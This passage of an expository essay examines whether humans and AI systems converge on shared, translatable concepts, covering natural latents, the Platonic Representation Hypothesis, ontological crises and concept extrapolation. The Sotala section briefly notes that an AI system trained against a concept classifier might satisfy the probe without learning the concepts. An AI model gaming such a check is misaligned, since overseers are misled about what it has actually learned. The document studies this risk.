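Only the third arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat proved that when two learners' arrangements both do so, the latents each learner files under any group of observables or a larger group containing it, taken together, determine the other learner's corresponding latents. An approximate version of the result covers arrangements that score nearly as well. The two learners may still distribute the information differently between broader and narrower concepts, so their concepts need not match one to one.

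Condensation shares the main weakness of natural latents, which is that a good solution may not exist. Demski notes that even an approximate one can be impossible. For example, suppose there are three switches, the number turned on is always even, and all the permitted settings are equally likely. Any two switches are independent, so their notebooks should share nothing. But then answering a question about all three means reading three bits, when two would do, since the third switch follows from the others. No arrangement of notebooks removes this waste. Demski also points out that the theory counts only the information fetched and ignores the computation needed to use it, which any real learner has to do.

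Translating one learner's concept sometimes takes several of another's, much as a word in one language may need a short phrase in another. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, gives the example of a random walk, in which a point moves up or down by a fixed amount at each moment. One learner might split the walk at moment 50, using the position there as a latent that separates what came before from what came after, and then split each half again. Another learner might make its first split at moment 40. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few of the second learner's nearly determine each of the first's. Eisenstat suspects that variables describing a visual scene behave similarly when their scales overlap, as those of a tree and its branches do.

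There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. On artificial data, features from a sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. On the openings of children's stories, they scored higher than both principal components and random directions. Principal components scored higher when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, which the sparse autoencoder split into many features such as "this word is *gym*". On random stretches of web text, no method found any shared concepts. Kirchner attributes this to using word positions as the observables, since nothing in particular tends to happen at the fifth word of a random passage. The agreed division of the data into observables therefore matters in practice as well as in theory.

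None of this tests the agreement theorem. Kirchner suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders with different seeds and checking whether their concepts agree as the theorem predicts. This would be a demanding test, because many features fail to reappear in the seed experiments.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorems describe what happens if natural latents exist. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that they are common. On this view, most details of any part of the world have no effect far away, and a fairly short summary captures what does. Human concepts would mostly correspond to such summaries, and a wide variety of other learners would arrive at them too. A weaker version holds only that the world offers a limited set of useful concepts, from which learners choose according to their needs.

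Both versions allow for differences in experience. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they would recognise it as a distinct kind of thing soon after moving somewhere cold.

Wentworth and Lorell draw two reasons to expect convergence from their theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a learner with limited capacity to transmit information will tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a learner that can't rely on any single input will tend to track it. Both reasons are sensible intuitions about what training favours, but neither is a proof.

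Wentworth and Lorell's evidence is mixed. They observe that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings before they hear it. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also share a kind of brain, which could explain the shared concepts without any contribution from the structure of the world. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that engineers can merge neural networks, but those networks are usually adapted from the same base model and so start out with the same concepts.

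### Sotala's proposal

An older proposal builds on the alternative explanation, similar brains. Sotala (2015), in *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, starts from concepts such as *well-being* and *rights*, which nobody can define by exact criteria. The paper reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI system built with similar mechanisms might therefore learn similar concepts without definitions. In terms of the theorem about chains of learners, Sotala proposes giving the machine something like a human prior.

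MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute Sotala worked with, lists the difficulties identified in the paper. Human thought depends on having a body, and evolution left quirks in it that no engineer would deliberately copy. People also form many concepts through social interaction. Finally, checking whether the method had worked would require comparing the machine's concepts with human ones.

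In the essay *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala considers a hypothesis close to Wentworth's, that each task and kind of data has one best way of organising information. Even then, Sotala says, people and machines would organise information alike only if the same way were best for both brain cells and digital computers, and if evolution had brought the brain close to it. Sotala thinks the first condition is probably false if taken literally. The second probably depends on the subject. People combine sight and touch almost as well as Bayes' rule allows, but their brains have had little time to evolve for abstract mathematics. This would put the largest differences in mathematics and science, where *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also places them.

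Sotala also suggests enforcing the similarity. Researchers would train a classifier to recognise concepts in recordings of human brain activity, then train the AI system until the same classifier could find those concepts in its activations. The system might learn to satisfy the classifier without learning the concepts, as with any training against a probe.

### How far neural networks converge

If concepts come from the world, learners with different designs should learn the same ones once they have enough data about the same things. The best-known claim that they do is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues. For each item in a collection of captioned pictures, they found its nearest neighbours in the activation space of an image model and in that of a language model that read only the captions, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. Language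 models that predicted text better overlapped more with image models. Huh and colleagues proposed that all such networks are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

The highest neighbour overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is well above chance, but most neighbours were not shared, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch was noise or a real difference.

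In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between models that turn texts into vectors, without showing it any text encoded by both models. In the best cases, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 with the target model's own vectors. This is the most direct evidence of translatability so far, because the method can work only if the two spaces have similar shapes. However, it compares whole vectors and does not show that the individual concepts inside them correspond.

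The most serious technical criticism is about measurement. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when the representations being compared have no real relationship. After they corrected for this, measures of overall shape no longer showed larger models converging, but the models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. This fits Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two copies of Pythia-160M, which were similar but far from identical.

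### Whether shared human data explains the convergence

Another objection is that the convergence is real but may come from human choices in the training data. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Both kinds of data therefore reflect the same human selection of subjects, at the same human scale. Two networks trained on such data could agree because both have learned how people see the world. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about the concepts of a learner trained on something else, such as particle collisions or the motions of galaxies.

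This is a strong objection to the claim that *any* capable learner would converge, because almost none of the evidence comes from learners with independent sources of data. Adding more datasets would only partly answer it, since people also design the instruments and decide what to record. But the objection shows only that the usual evidence is not enough to determine whether other learners would have different concepts.

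AlphaZero is a partial exception, because it developed many human chess concepts without training on any human games. The structure of the game presumably explains this. But chess is a favourable case, because people invented the rules, and humans and AlphaZero pursue the same goal with the same moves. A better test would be to train one network on photographs of a set of places and another on radar or sound recordings of different places, then see whether a translator like that of Jha and colleagues could connect them.

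Present-day models' concepts could be translatable because the models learned from people or because the world itself led them to converge. The cause matters less for these models than for later ones trained differently. If translatability comes from learning from people, a company that moves from human text towards reinforcement learning or synthetic data would remove its cause, whereas convergence that came from the world itself would survive the change.

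### When a learner replaces its own world model

The same problem can arise within a single learner. A scientist who stops thinking of heat as a fluid and starts thinking of it as motion has a new ontology, and must decide what to do with the old concepts. We can treat the scientist as Alice before the change and Bob after it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that if the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains all the dependence between them, then any natural latent of the old theory can be translated into the new one. Temperature can be translated for this reason, but the quantity of heat fluid in a body cannot, because the fluid theory made wrong predictions about it. Rubbing two objects together produces heat for as long as the rubbing lasts, which a fixed stock of fluid could not do.

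A change in a system's concepts is more serious when its goals refer to the old ones. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, a program whose goal is to increase the heat fluid in a room no longer has a defined goal once its world model contains no such fluid.

De Blanc looks for the closest correspondence between the two models, each of which consists of a set of states and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. The correspondence is a map from new states to old ones, chosen so that predicting and then translating gives nearly the same result as translating and then predicting. Suppose the old model had only the states *hot*, worth 10, and *cold*, worth 0, and the new one has *high*, *medium* and *low*. If the best map sends *high* to *hot*, *low* to *cold*, and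 *medium* to each with probability one half, then *high* is worth 10, *medium* 5 and *low* 0.

This gives an answer whenever the models have similar dynamics, but the answer may be wrong. If two old states respond the same way to every action, the dynamics do not determine which of them a new state corresponds to. A system that valued only one of them could end up pursuing the other. The rotation of size and brightness raises the same difficulty.

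Stuart Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation* aims to extend a concept sensibly to new situations, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). For example, a system that recognises hot dogs might encounter a new combination of sausage and bread, or a system that uses Newton's concept of mass might learn that special relativity is true.

The second example shows that a concept can have more than one good extension. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and the masses of two bodies add up when they stick together. Now suppose two bodies of 1 kg each collide head-on at 60 per cent of the speed of light and stick. Relativity offers two successors to mass:

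- *Rest mass* is the same for every observer, but it does not add up. The bodies have 1 kg each before the collision, and the combined body has 2.5 kg.
- *Relativistic mass* adds up, since each body has 1.25 kg before the collision. But it depends on the observer, and someone travelling alongside one of the bodies would assign it only 1 kg.

Rest mass and relativistic mass differ by about one part in two trillion at 300 metres per second, so no ordinary measurement made before relativity could have shown which of them "mass" referred to. The old concept translates into the new theory for all the cases it was made for. The natural latents theorem does not determine which of the two successors to use in new cases, because natural latents carry over only for the observables on which the old theory was right. Modern physicists mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, largely because they find it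 more convenient.

Choosing an extension of *well-being* would matter much more. A system could look for two extensions that fit every past example but differ on the case at hand, and ask a person which one to use. The system could still miss some ambiguities, and the person may never have had to choose between the two extensions either.
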